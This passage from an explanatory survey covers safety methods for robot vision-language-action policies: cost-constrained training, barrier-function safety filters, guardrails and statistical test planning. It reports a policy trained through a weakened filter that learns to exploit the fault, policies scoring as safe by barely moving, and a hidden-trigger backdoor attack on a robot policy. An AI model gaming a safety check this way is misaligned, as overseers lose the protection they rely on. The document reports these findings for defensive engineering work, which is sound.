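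This saves a lot of labelling, but the resulting scores are weak. On the SafeVLA navigation benchmark, the model rated an unsafe image as riskier than a safe one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were more informative about how unsafe a whole episode was. Tetteh and Fleming give another reason to check such scores before relying on them. They used an older image-and-text model to detect danger on a simulated racetrack, and none of its scores rose before a collision.

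Tayal and Nambi tested five simulated tasks, with 200 attempts each. Their success rate counts only attempts without a violation, while Zhang and colleagues' rate counts the others too:

| Task | No safety training: success | No safety training: cost | SafeVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: success | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 0.08 | 45.7 | 0.22 | 2.66 | 0.32 | 1.3 |
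| Wheeled robot | 0.30 | 22.2 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 0.54 | 6.90 |
| Home navigation | 0.45 | 13.2 | 0.59 | 1.82 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Home fetching | 0.15 | 14.1 | 0.34 | 8.98 | 0.49 | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 0.10 | 45.0 | 0.34 | 13.4 | 0.45 | 3.50 |

The two definitions of success give very different rates. SafeVLA's navigation success rate is 86.5% in its own paper and 59% here, on the same benchmark and at nearly the same safety cost. If the two versions of the policy behave alike, about a third of the navigation successes reported in SafeVLA's paper would have involved a violation, as would nearly half of the fetching successes.

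ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA on both measures in every task. Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57%, but the costs in their table give reductions of 51%, 53%, 21%, 39% and 74% for the five tasks, a mean of about 47%. At one point the paper's text says the cost on the car task was zero, which would make the average 57%, but the table gives 1.3.

Many violations remain. The fetching policy had an average cost of 5.50, and about half of its attempts either failed or included a violation. The wheeled robot's cost was 6.90 with a limit of 3.0, and the arm's was 3.50 with a limit of 2.0. A reviewer should therefore ask for the measured cost as well as the limit, because training under a constraint doesn't show that the policy met it.

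#### What the gate and the rubric contribute

To separate the effects of the gate and the critic, Tayal and Nambi tested a policy on the wheeled robot's task that used the same critic but applied a penalty in every situation, with an adjustable multiplier. It succeeded in 33% of attempts at a cost of 7.80, compared with 54% and 6.90 for the gated policy and 34% and 14.6 for SafeVLA. The critic seems to account for most of the reduction in cost, and the gate for most of the gain in success. This fits the idea that a penalty applied everywhere makes a robot too cautious, but the result comes from only one task.

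A second experiment replaced the rubric with a plain signal for whether the robot had collided:

| Task | Collision signal: success | Collision signal: cost | Rubric: success | Rubric: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.31 | 2.80 | 0.54 | 6.90 |
| Home navigation | 0.65 | 1.60 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Home fetching | 0.60 | 7.14 | 0.49 | 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 3.50 |

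The rubric beat the collision signal on both task success and safety cost only in home navigation. With the wheeled robot and the arm, the collision signal cut safety cost by more than half but also greatly reduced success. Tayal and Nambi explain that the gate switches to safety too early when the signal gives no information before a collision. A developer with a strict safety requirement might still prefer the policy with fewer violations.

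The threshold δ adjusts caution more directly. In the car task, raising it from 0 to 0.15 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.08 and lowered success only from 42% to 41%. Raising it to 0.20 lowered success to 37%. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because the main results give 32% for what the paper describes as the same setting.

Tayal and Nambi ran the whole study in simulators and offer no formal guarantee. They point out that the critic can learn the safety boundary only in situations the robot has visited. When unsafe events are very rare, the developer has to set the threshold largely by hand.

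### When safety costs performance

A safety limit can only rule out policies, so the best policy that respects the limit can't earn more reward than the best policy overall. When SafeVLA succeeds more often than FLaRe, either FLaRe's training had not found the best policy and avoiding violations helped SafeVLA's training find a better one, or the reward doesn't match success exactly.

Avoiding violations helps a robot complete its task when the violations would get in the way, such as getting stuck in a corner on the way to a sofa. In Zhang and colleagues' data, FLaRe's attempts with more violations were also more likely to fail. *SafeDojo* gives a similar explanation for robot arms, since a collision on a shortcut can block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target away.

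It also provides some evidence from hardware. Its team gave a real robot arm five tabletop tasks with a box in the way, and ran 50 trials of each method:

| Method | Success, with or without contact | Success without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 36% | 14% |
| SafeVLA | 40% | 36% |
| *SafeDojo* | 76% | 70% |

SafeVLA's training made the arm much safer than training for success alone, without lowering its success rate. *SafeDojo*'s method did better still, although part of its lead probably comes from practice in a world model. Another method that practised in a world model, but without a safety constraint, succeeded in 66% of trials but touched the box in most of those. Touching the box is a mild violation and 50 trials is a small sample, but the direction of the result agrees with the simulations.

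Starting from a competent policy helps too, because a penalty can teach an unskilled robot to stand still. Zhang and colleagues' navigation policy already succeeded in 43% of attempts before safety training. Its safety cost fell below the limit within about the first million of 15 million steps, and its success rate kept rising afterwards. The fetching policy started at 14% and still improved, so modest skill may be enough.

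A safety constraint reduces performance when the safe way of doing the task is slower or harder. *SafeDojo* reports simulation tests on tasks that required moving two objects one after the other. SafeVLA's training achieved 38% success, compared with 49% for reinforcement learning without a constraint. The constraint did not raise the rate of success without a collision, which was about 31% for both methods. The SafeVLA policy took more steps on average, so some attempts may have run out of time.

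Safety training can do little to raise the success rate of a policy that already succeeds almost every time, and can lower that rate, as it did for Fan and colleagues' policy. An overly strong penalty can also hurt task performance, as did the fixed penalty in fetching and the high starting multiplier in *SafeDojo*.

A policy can also achieve a low cost by making little progress on its task. In 1,000 test episodes on Tetteh and Fleming's racetrack, no policy completed even the first stage of the route. The average cost rose almost exactly in line with the distance driven, so the policies that looked safest had mostly moved less. Developers should therefore report progress alongside cost, even for failed attempts.

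Once training has settled, the multiplier λ is approximately the reward that the policy would gain if the developer raised the limit by one unit. If λ is near zero, raising the limit slightly would gain almost no reward. A high and stable λ means that the policy is giving up substantial reward to stay within the limit. The developer can then look for a way to meet the limit with less loss of reward, such as using a better sensor, before anyone proposes to relax it.

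The kitchen arm would probably show both patterns. Not hitting glasses should help it clear the table, because a broken glass ends the job. Staying below 0.25 metres per second near a seated guest will add seconds to the task however well the arm learns, so in a test with a tight time limit, some runs would fail because the arm kept to the safe speed.

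## Designing runtime protection together with the policy

Training under a cost limit makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out, so a robot that works near people also needs runtime protection. A common kind is the safety filter, a program that sits between the policy and the motors. It lets safe commands through unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the closest command it calculates to be safe.

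### How a filter limits the arm's speed

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, written h, which measures how much margin the robot has left. It is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative during a violation. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the condition that such a filter enforces:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

The gain α is a positive number that the developer chooses. The condition lets a large margin shrink quickly and a small one only slowly. Once the margin reaches zero, it can't shrink any further.

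Suppose the kitchen arm's gripper is 1.0 metre from a person who is standing still, and it must stay at least 0.4 metres away. The margin h is then 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 metres. If the gripper approaches at speed v, the margin shrinks at the same speed, so at distance d the condition becomes

v ≤ α × (d − 0.4).

With a gain of 1.5 per second, the highest allowed speed is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 metres per second. If the policy commands 1.2, the filter sends 0.9 to the motors. It would pass a command of 0.7 unchanged. The cap falls as the gripper gets closer:

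| Distance to the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.9 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0 |
| 0.3 m | The arm must back away at 0.15 m/s or more. |

In three dimensions, this filter limits only the arm's movement towards the person. If someone leans in to 30 centimetres from the arm, the filter makes the arm back away but still lets it sweep sideways at full speed. That would break the kitchen arm's requirement of at most 0.25 metres per second at that distance, so the developer needs a separate speed limit.

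### What the guarantee assumes

In the mathematical model, a robot that starts with a positive margin and always meets this condition never crosses the limit. The real arm may still cross it, because the arm differs from the model in what it senses, how it moves and how quickly it reacts.

The filter needs an accurate estimate of the distance. If the estimate is 10 centimetres too long, the arm can come within 0.3 metres of the person instead of 0.4. The example also assumes that the person stands still. If they walk towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second, the arm has to slow to 0.4 metres per second to meet the same condition, so the filter must either measure people's speed or assume a cautious value.

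The simple model also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. Suppose the real arm can slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second, and the policy keeps commanding 1.2 metres per second. With a gain of 1.5, the filter intervenes when the arm is 1.2 metres from the person. The arm needs 0.72 metres to stop, so it can stop 0.48 metres away. With a gain of 3, the filter doesn't intervene until 0.8 metres, and the arm stops only 0.08 metres from the person. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in a simple simulation where the filter ignored a limit on acceleration: 99.95% of runs were safe with a gain of 0.5, but none were with a gain of 3.

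Computers also check the condition at intervals. Yang and colleagues prove that it still holds approximately if the gain multiplied by the time between checks is no more than 1, and that the error shrinks as checks get more frequent. The arm in the example can use up at most 3% of its remaining margin between checks at 50 checks a second, but could travel from 1.0 metre to 0.1 metres between checks at one a second.

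This proof doesn't cover measurements that arrive late. The humanoid in the *FAITH* study received a new laser scan ten times a second, so its latest scan could be a tenth of a second old. In that time, an arm moving at 0.9 metres per second travels 9 centimetres. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how delay or sensor noise affected their robot. A developer can allow for both by increasing the minimum distance. Adding 10 centimetres for sensor noise and 9 for delay lowers the arm's speed limit at a distance of 1 metre from 0.9 to about 0.6 metres per second.

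### A filter in training compared with one added later

A developer can add a safety filter to a finished policy or train the policy with the filter in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training with the filter need not reduce performance in the long run. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which leaves a command unchanged if the robot can stay safe indefinitely after it and otherwise substitutes a command that meets this condition. The theorem also requires that training start from situations where staying safe is possible, that the environment and its rewards stay the same over time, and that the same filter run after deployment.

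Under those conditions the robot never breaks the rules, even during training, and a learning algorithm that would settle on a good policy without the filter still does so with it. The resulting policy, run through the filter, can score as well as the best safe policy, because the filter leaves every safe behaviour available. The filter also turns every unsafe command into a safe one, so the policy can't score higher by commanding something unsafe.

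Nobody has a perfect safety filter for a complicated robot, so Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed command, followed by a backup manoeuvre, and allowed the command only if the car could then come to a stop. It had no violations during training in five runs on each of two tasks, but this depended on a good simulator and on the fact that a stopped car is safe. The second used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than two training methods without a filter. Both filtered policies ended up scoring at least as well as the unfiltered ones.

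Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, compared the two approaches directly. They simulated a game in which four-legged robots try to reach a line past an opponent, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They trained policies with four existing safety methods, then added to each the same filter that their own policy had trained with. In this table, each arrow shows the change when they added the filter:

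| Training method | Symmetric game: wins | Symmetric game: safe runs | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Cost limit enforced at each update | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
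| Adjustable multiplier | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |
| Filter in training and in use | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |

The added filter usually made the robots safer, but in the attack-and-defence game it lowered the win rates of three of the four policies by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting them. The policy that had trained with the filter had learned to avoid the interruptions. Even with the filter, that policy broke a rule in about a tenth of its games. The gap between policies trained with and without the filter may be smaller in a kitchen, where people are less likely to provoke unsafe moves than an opponent who is trying to win.

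The *FAITH* study found a similar effect without an opponent. Its filter is a small neural network that learns to make the least change needed for safety. Training a simulated car's policy without accounting for the filter's corrections lowered its score from 19.2 to 9.0. Training a new policy through a finished, frozen filter worked about as well as training both together, so developers can test a filter once and keep it when they retrain the policy.

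But a policy trained through a faulty filter can learn to exploit the fault. In the simple simulation, where the reward was highest outside the safe zone, Zhang and colleagues weakened the filter by cutting its maximum safety penalty to a quarter. The policy's score rose, but the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 0.01%. A developer should test the filter thoroughly before training a policy through it, and again afterwards on the commands the new policy produces.

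### How a policy comes to rely on its filter

When the gripper is 1.0 metre from the person, for example, the speed cap is 0.9 metres per second. A policy that commands 1.2 metres per second and a policy that commands 0.9 both move the arm at 0.9 and earn the same reward, so training never teaches the policy to slow down by itself.

Yang and colleagues measured this with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts:

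| What training included | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither a filter nor a safety penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy with no safety training. Adding a penalty fixed most of this. The penalty has one part for how far a command breaks the barrier condition and another for how much the filter has to change the command. In the example, the command of 1.2 breaks the condition by 0.3 and the second part is also about 0.3, so the policy loses about 0.6 points before weighting, while a command of 0.9 incurs no penalty.

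Training with the penalty alone produced almost the same unaided success as training with the penalty and filter together. The filter mainly prevented violations during training and sped up learning. Yang and colleagues use their results to argue for running a humanoid without a filter, because noisy position estimates make a filter hard to use on real hardware. But removing the filter raised the failure rate in their simulation from 1.0% to 7.3%, an increase that is hard to justify for a robot near people if the filter's sensors work.

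A policy that relies on its filter can also exceed the kitchen arm's failure budget, which allowed the policy 1 dangerous approach per 100 tasks and let runtime protection miss 1 in 100 of those. Such a policy might make 50 dangerous approaches per 100 tasks. Even if the filter still missed only 1 in 100, the arm could hit someone hard once in 200 tasks instead of once in 10,000. This is another reason for tests to count the policy's own commands. Developers can also run the policy in simulation with the filter off.

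### An add-on filter for a finished VLA

The barrier function needs a distance to an obstacle, but a VLA works from camera images and doesn't output one. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built AEGIS, an add-on that supplies this distance. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space. AEGIS then fits an egg-shaped envelope around the object and another around the gripper, and the barrier function keeps the two apart. The filter calculation takes about a third of a millisecond per step, and the VLA needs no retraining.

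The team added obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks and ran 1,600 episodes with the VLA π0.5. The completion rates include runs with collisions:

| Measure | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision, all tasks | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Tasks completed, all tasks | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Runs without a collision, long tasks | 16.5% | 59.8% |
| Tasks completed, long tasks | 54.3% | 46.3% |

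The obstacle-avoidance add-on helped overall, because a toppled carton can hide or block the target, but it reduced completions on long tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that rarely appear in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, where it may behave erratically. They suggest adding such positions to the training data, which would require the developer to plan for the add-on before training.

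About 31% of runs still had a collision, despite the paper's proof that the gripper won't hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that AEGIS has identified the right object and that the envelopes fully enclose the object and the gripper. In practice, the model sometimes named the wrong object or got its position wrong, and the step that removes stray depth readings could make the object look smaller than it was. The barrier also covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit something.

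### A small module that a program can check

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) puts the safety part inside the policy. In its design, FEARL, a large model interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small neural network. The small network also receives readings from simple safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the final action. It has only two layers of 32 units, which makes it small enough for a verification program to analyse.

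Before release, the program searches for regions of sensor readings in which the small network chooses a safe action whatever the large model sends it. Even if the large model imagines an object that isn't there, the result still holds. The method is statistical, so up to 0.5% of the certified region may be wrong, with 99.99% confidence in that bound. Outside the region, a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces unsafe ones. The arrows in this table show the effect of the shield in simulation:

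| Task | Certified share of possible inputs | Success | Runs with a violation | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around a flat arena | 99.4% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor navigation, VLA | 91.2% | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

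The certified share is a fraction of possible inputs, not of operating time, so a robot that spends most of its day near furniture may spend much of it outside the certified region. In the VLA version, the shield replaced only about one action in 90, yet success fell by 12 percentage points. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but a few replacements at a narrow doorway could be enough to strand the robot.

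Corsi and colleagues ran 18 episodes on a real wheeled robot. The success rate was 61.1% with or without the shield, but the shield reduced the collision rate from 27.8% to zero. Zero collisions in 18 episodes is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. The robot could only turn or drive forward, and the method handles only hazards that simple sensors can measure. The method could keep the kitchen robot's base away from a wall, but not recognise that a glass is too close to the table's edge.

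### Training a VLA to stop partway through a task

A policy may refuse a forbidden task at the start yet continue one that is already under way. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting an ordinary VLA begin a task and then handing control to a version trained not to do it. Some of those versions never turned on a stove when they had control from the start, but turned it on every time they took over halfway. Others stopped the task by dropping the bottle they were holding.

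The paper's own method, SAFI, takes demonstrations of the forbidden task and changes the target at every moment to keeping the arm still and the gripper as it is. The VLA trains on these targets together with the original demonstrations of permitted tasks. After a takeover in simulation, the original VLA finished the forbidden task in 99.7% of runs, while the SAFI version finished it in 1.3%, with no drops or falls. When the VLA was instead trained to move its arm back to a home position, it still finished 11.6% of forbidden tasks and caused an incident in 4.1% of runs. A cruder method, which trained the VLA away from the demonstrated actions, often prevented completion but drove the motor commands to their limits in every run.

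SAFI only slightly reduced success on permitted tasks, from 99.2% to 96.9% in one group and from 94.2% to 93.1% in another. When Liu and colleagues left these tasks out of training, success on them fell to zero. After a takeover, the held object moved about 3 centimetres on average, compared with about 28 for the home-position method.

These results come from simulation, one VLA and one training run per setting. A learned stop isn't guaranteed to work, so it can't replace an emergency stop. The team applied it only to tasks where a scripted test had shown that holding still was safe.

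### When freezing is dangerous

Stopping in place works well for an arm holding a bottle, but badly for a robot that is already creating a hazard. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in the air, possibly within the child's reach. Kim, Chen and colleagues would rather have the robot slow down, keep 1 metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3, and put the pan down somewhere farther away.

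The developer of the kitchen arm therefore has to choose a fallback for each kind of situation:

| Situation | What freezing does | A better fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper is empty and a person is close. | It is usually safe. | Hold still. |
| The gripper holds a hot pan and a child is coming. | It leaves the pan within reach. | Move away slowly and put the pan down. |
| The gripper has closed on a finger. | It keeps squeezing. | Open the gripper and back away. |
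| A glass is half on the shelf. | It is safe only while the grip holds. | Finish placing the glass. |

An ordinary filter searches for the nearest safe command, so it has no command to return when no action is completely safe. *FAITH*'s filter instead chooses the action whose predicted worst violation is smallest. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues pushed a humanoid standing near an area that represented a person. With the filter, it stayed out of the area in 85% of trials, compared with 22% for a policy trained only to walk and balance. When the push was too strong, the filtered humanoid fell away from the person instead of keeping its balance. In trials where every method entered the area, the filtered humanoid intruded about 40% less deeply than the unfiltered robot.

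A simpler filter that limited only walking speed also kept the robot out in up to 84.5% of trials, so much of the benefit didn't depend on learning how to fall. The researchers measured how far the robot intruded, not how hard it would have hit someone. They also showed the behaviour on a real humanoid beside boxes, but gave no failure rates.

### Whether guardrails have to be separate

Kim and colleagues argue that a general-purpose robot can't be safe enough if all its protection is inside the model or in one external check. A model may behave well on average, but if it errs in an unfamiliar situation and there is no external check, the robot will act on the error. An external force limit misses dangers that depend on context, and a language model used as the check may recognise them but react too slowly to prevent a collision.

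The proposed guardrail combines monitors that assess the robot's perception, plans and commands with two gates. The decision gate can reject a plan, such as serving peanuts to an allergic guest. The action gate limits the robot's movements, and no command can bypass it. The guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, so that the same mistake is less likely to affect both. Its parts should also be separate enough for developers to test and replace one without retraining the rest.

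The main reply, from Sinha and colleagues, is that a guardrail for a robot with many jobs may need to recognize an equally broad range of dangers. Today that probably requires another large model, which may have learned from the same web data as the policy and have the same gaps. Such a guardrail is also as hard to verify as the policy. Kim and colleagues accept that the guardrail's independence from the policy is difficult to ensure in this case and call for ways to measure it.

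*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a general trade-off between broad coverage and strong enforcement. The robot designs above fit that pattern. FEARL gives strong assurance about distances but none about meaning. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to decide what to avoid, and mistakes in that step cause some of its remaining collisions.

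The reply is a good objection to relying on a single, all-purpose guardrail, but a weaker one to keeping a separate action gate, because enforcing limits on force, speed and distance doesn't require much understanding. Kim and colleagues offer arguments and imagined examples but no experiment, so their evidence doesn't justify the word "necessary". A separate physical layer is still the sensible choice for a home robot, because none of the policies in these studies was reliably safe by itself.

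Separate parts can still be designed together. If both gates apply their strictest rules, the robot may reject tasks it could do safely. Kim and colleagues suggest that the decision gate approve the hot-pan plan on condition that the action gate can keep the robot 1 metre from the child. The action gate also has to apply cautious limits until the slower decision gate finishes. Developers can then train the policy with the finished guardrail in place, so the policy learns to avoid proposals the gates would reject.

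### Asking a person when the model is uncertain

When a gate can't approve a plan, the robot can ask someone. Deciding how much doubt justifies a question is difficult. One method in Kim and colleagues' design is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a threshold.

For example, a developer might collect 99 instructions for which people have agreed on the right action, and record the probability the model gave to each right action. The developer sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 95th as the threshold. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least that high. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person for help. As long as new instructions resemble the old ones, the robot will keep the right action at least 95% of the time, on average.

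Suppose the threshold is 0.20 and someone tells the arm to put a bowl away. The model gives 0.55 to the cupboard, 0.35 to the dishwasher and 0.10 to the bin. Two actions pass, so the robot asks whether the bowl is clean. Aiming for 99% instead of 95% would lower the threshold, so more actions would pass and the robot would ask more questions.

The 95% is an average over all instructions, so the rate could be much worse for a rare and dangerous kind of instruction. Kim and colleagues also warn that large models' uncertainty estimates are poor, especially in unfamiliar conditions. The method detects uncertainty about which action is right, so it won't help when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong action. If serving the guest peanuts is wrong but is the only action that passes the threshold, the robot serves them without asking. The developer can add a rule that makes the robot ask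 regardless of the model's confidence, such as before serving nuts to anyone whose allergies aren't on record.

People also take time to answer, so the robot has to be safe while it waits. It should ask about the hot pan before picking it up. If a question comes up while it is holding the pan, it should put the pan down out of reach before asking. It also needs a default action in case nobody replies.

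## Testing safety and performance in the same evaluation

Once the policy, filter and fallbacks work together, developers test the whole robot against its requirements. The kitchen arm has to clear tables while staying within its limits on dangerous approaches and hard contacts. Developers should measure both on the same runs with the same settings. If they test them separately, the arm may pass the safety test at a slow, cautious setting and the performance test at a fast one, even if no single setting passes both.

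### Writing the test plan first

Before the first run, the developer writes down which version is being tested, the pass mark for each requirement, the number of runs and how to choose the scenes. The developer also has to define what counts as a violation. If an operator presses the emergency stop because the arm is heading for someone's hand, that run should count, even though nobody was hurt. A team that waits until afterwards to define violations will be tempted to drop the run as an operator's mistake.

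Testers record whether each run succeeded and any violations that occurred. They count dangerous approaches from a log of the policy's own commands, and they count hard contacts from what the arm actually did, so one set of runs can supply evidence for both limits.

Benchmarks combine success and safety in different ways. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops a simulated run at the first violation and counts it as a failure, so its success rate includes only safe successes. This method is simple and strict, but it doesn't record how severe the violation was or what the robot would have done next. Fan and colleagues let the run continue and score the recording afterwards, which gives developers more information. On real hardware, though, a severe violation has to end the run.

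Runs in which the robot doesn't do the task need a safety score too. Liu and colleagues tested ways to make a policy ignore an attacker's hidden trigger. One method cut the attack's success rate from 87.5% to zero, but the share of runs with drops or other physical incidents went from 37.5% to 40%.

### Sorting violations by severity

A contact of 201 newtons and one of 500 both break a 200-newton limit. Fan and colleagues separate them with a severity score:

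severity = (measured value − limit) ÷ (severe value − limit), capped at 1.

The severe value for force is set at 400 newtons, so 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5 and 500 scores 1. Each run gets the score of its worst violation. In the simulated kitchens, the policy π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, in 12.3% of runs, compared with 19.8% for π0.5. But when π0 broke a rule, the average severity was about 0.57, compared with 0.40 for π0.5.

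The score doesn't measure injury. Pushing a salt shaker 10 millimetres scores 1, the same as a 400-newton impact. For a robot that works near people, the developer should sort violations by the harm they could do and give each level its own rule. These figures are invented:

| Level | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | The arm hits a person with more than 100 newtons, or drops a knife. | Testing stops until the team finds the cause. |
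| Serious | The policy commands a dangerous approach. | The tests must support a rate below 1 in 100 tasks. |
| Minor | The arm pushes a cup more than 5 millimetres. | At most 1 task in 20. |

With separate rules, a low rate of disturbed cups can't make up for a blow to someone's hand.

Severe violations can also be brief. In Fan and colleagues' data, the force typically stayed above the limit for one to four control steps, or at most a fifth of a second, while a displaced object usually stayed displaced. A tester who inspects the table afterwards may find a moved cup but miss the excessive force, so the force sensor has to record every step.

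### How many clean runs are enough

If a robot violates a rule in a share p of its tasks, the chance of n runs without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, the developer needs enough runs that a robot with a true rate of 1 in 100 would get through them cleanly at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 299.

At two minutes per clearing, that takes about 10 hours. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 runs, or 1,000 hours. As a rule of thumb, n clean runs support a rate below about 3 ÷ n. The 95% means that a robot over the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this robot is within the limit.

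A plan can allow for some violations if it includes more runs:

| Violations allowed | Runs needed to support a rate below 1 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The longer tests are less likely to fail a good robot. A robot with a true violation rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing the 299-run test, but less than a 1% chance of failing the 773-run test. The developer has to choose the test in advance. If a team plans 299 runs but continues to 473 whenever it sees exactly one violation, the chance of passing a robot whose true rate is 1 in 100 rises from about 5% to 7.6%.

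The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the robot's future work. If the developer does 30 runs in each of ten kitchens, and the danger depends mostly on the kitchen, the effective sample size is closer to 10 than to 300. Finding no safety problems in ten kitchens is consistent with a problem in up to 26% of kitchens. The same number of runs therefore gives better evidence when spread across more kitchens.

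When the kitchen arm's requirement is divided between the policy and runtime protection, the policy must complete 299 clean tasks, and runtime protection must catch 299 dangerous approaches without a miss. The second test is harder to arrange, because a policy that makes one dangerous approach in 200 tasks would need almost 60,000 tasks to produce 299. The developer can instead use a dummy hand to repeat scenes where the policy has already made dangerous approaches, including those with a steamed-up lens.

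### A release decision between two candidates

Suppose the developer tests two versions of the kitchen arm's policy in 300 runs each. The plan requires evidence that dangerous approaches happen in fewer than 1% of tasks. It also requires a success rate of at least 80%, so that an arm that does nothing can't pass.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, including runs with a violation | 92% | 88% |
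| Runs with a dangerous approach | 3 | 0 |
| Observed rate | 1% | 0% |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | about 2.6% | just under 1% |
| Decision | Does not pass | Passes |

A team that looked only at Candidate A's observed violation rate, which is exactly 1%, might accept it, even though a policy with a true rate of 2.5% could produce the same result. A team that subtracted the violation rate from the success rate would also choose A, by 91 points to 88.

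The test doesn't prove that B is safer than A. If both were equally safe and produced three violations between them, A would have a 12% chance of producing all three. The 4-point difference in success could also be due to chance. B passes because the developer has to show that a policy is within the limit before releasing it, and the test provides that evidence only for B. The team can investigate A's three violations, change the policy and test the new version from the start.

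### Adding tests near known hazards

Ordinary runs rarely include a child reaching across the table while the arm carries a knife. Developers therefore add scenes from their hazard list and start some of them partway through a task. They should report these results separately. Five violations in 50 staged reaches might reveal a serious fault, but they don't mean that 10% of ordinary table-clearing runs would include a violation.

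SafeVLA's tests with new colours and lighting showed that varying the conditions also matters. Because every real run takes time, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to choose the most informative combinations of camera angle, table height and object position within a limit of 100 runs.

#### HazardArena

A robot may leave a dangerous task unfinished because it recognises the danger or because it is clumsy. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations with pairs of tasks that need almost the same movement. In one pair, the tasks are to put a power bank on a tray and to put it on a stove. A robot that completes the tray task but not the stove task may have recognised the danger. If it completes neither, the test gives little evidence of whether it recognises the danger.

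They also record how far the robot gets. An attempt begins when the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object. The robot "commits" when it reaches a position from which the harmful result is close to happening. One policy inserted an object into a power socket slightly less often than another (34% against 36%), so it would have looked safer from completion rates alone, but it was more dangerous because it committed to the action more often (62% against 46%).

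Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs only on safe tasks. As the VLAs improved at those tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones. By the end of training, π0 succeeded at 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones in simulation, and it committed to the unsafe action in 61% of runs.

They then tested π0 on a real arm, with 100 runs per instruction and a soft mannequin in place of a baby. They compared safe-only training with training that added demonstrations of refusing:

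| Task | Safe-only training: safe task completed | Safe-only training: unsafe task completed | With refusals: safe task completed | With refusals: unsafe task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
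| Discard an item that may be valuable | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

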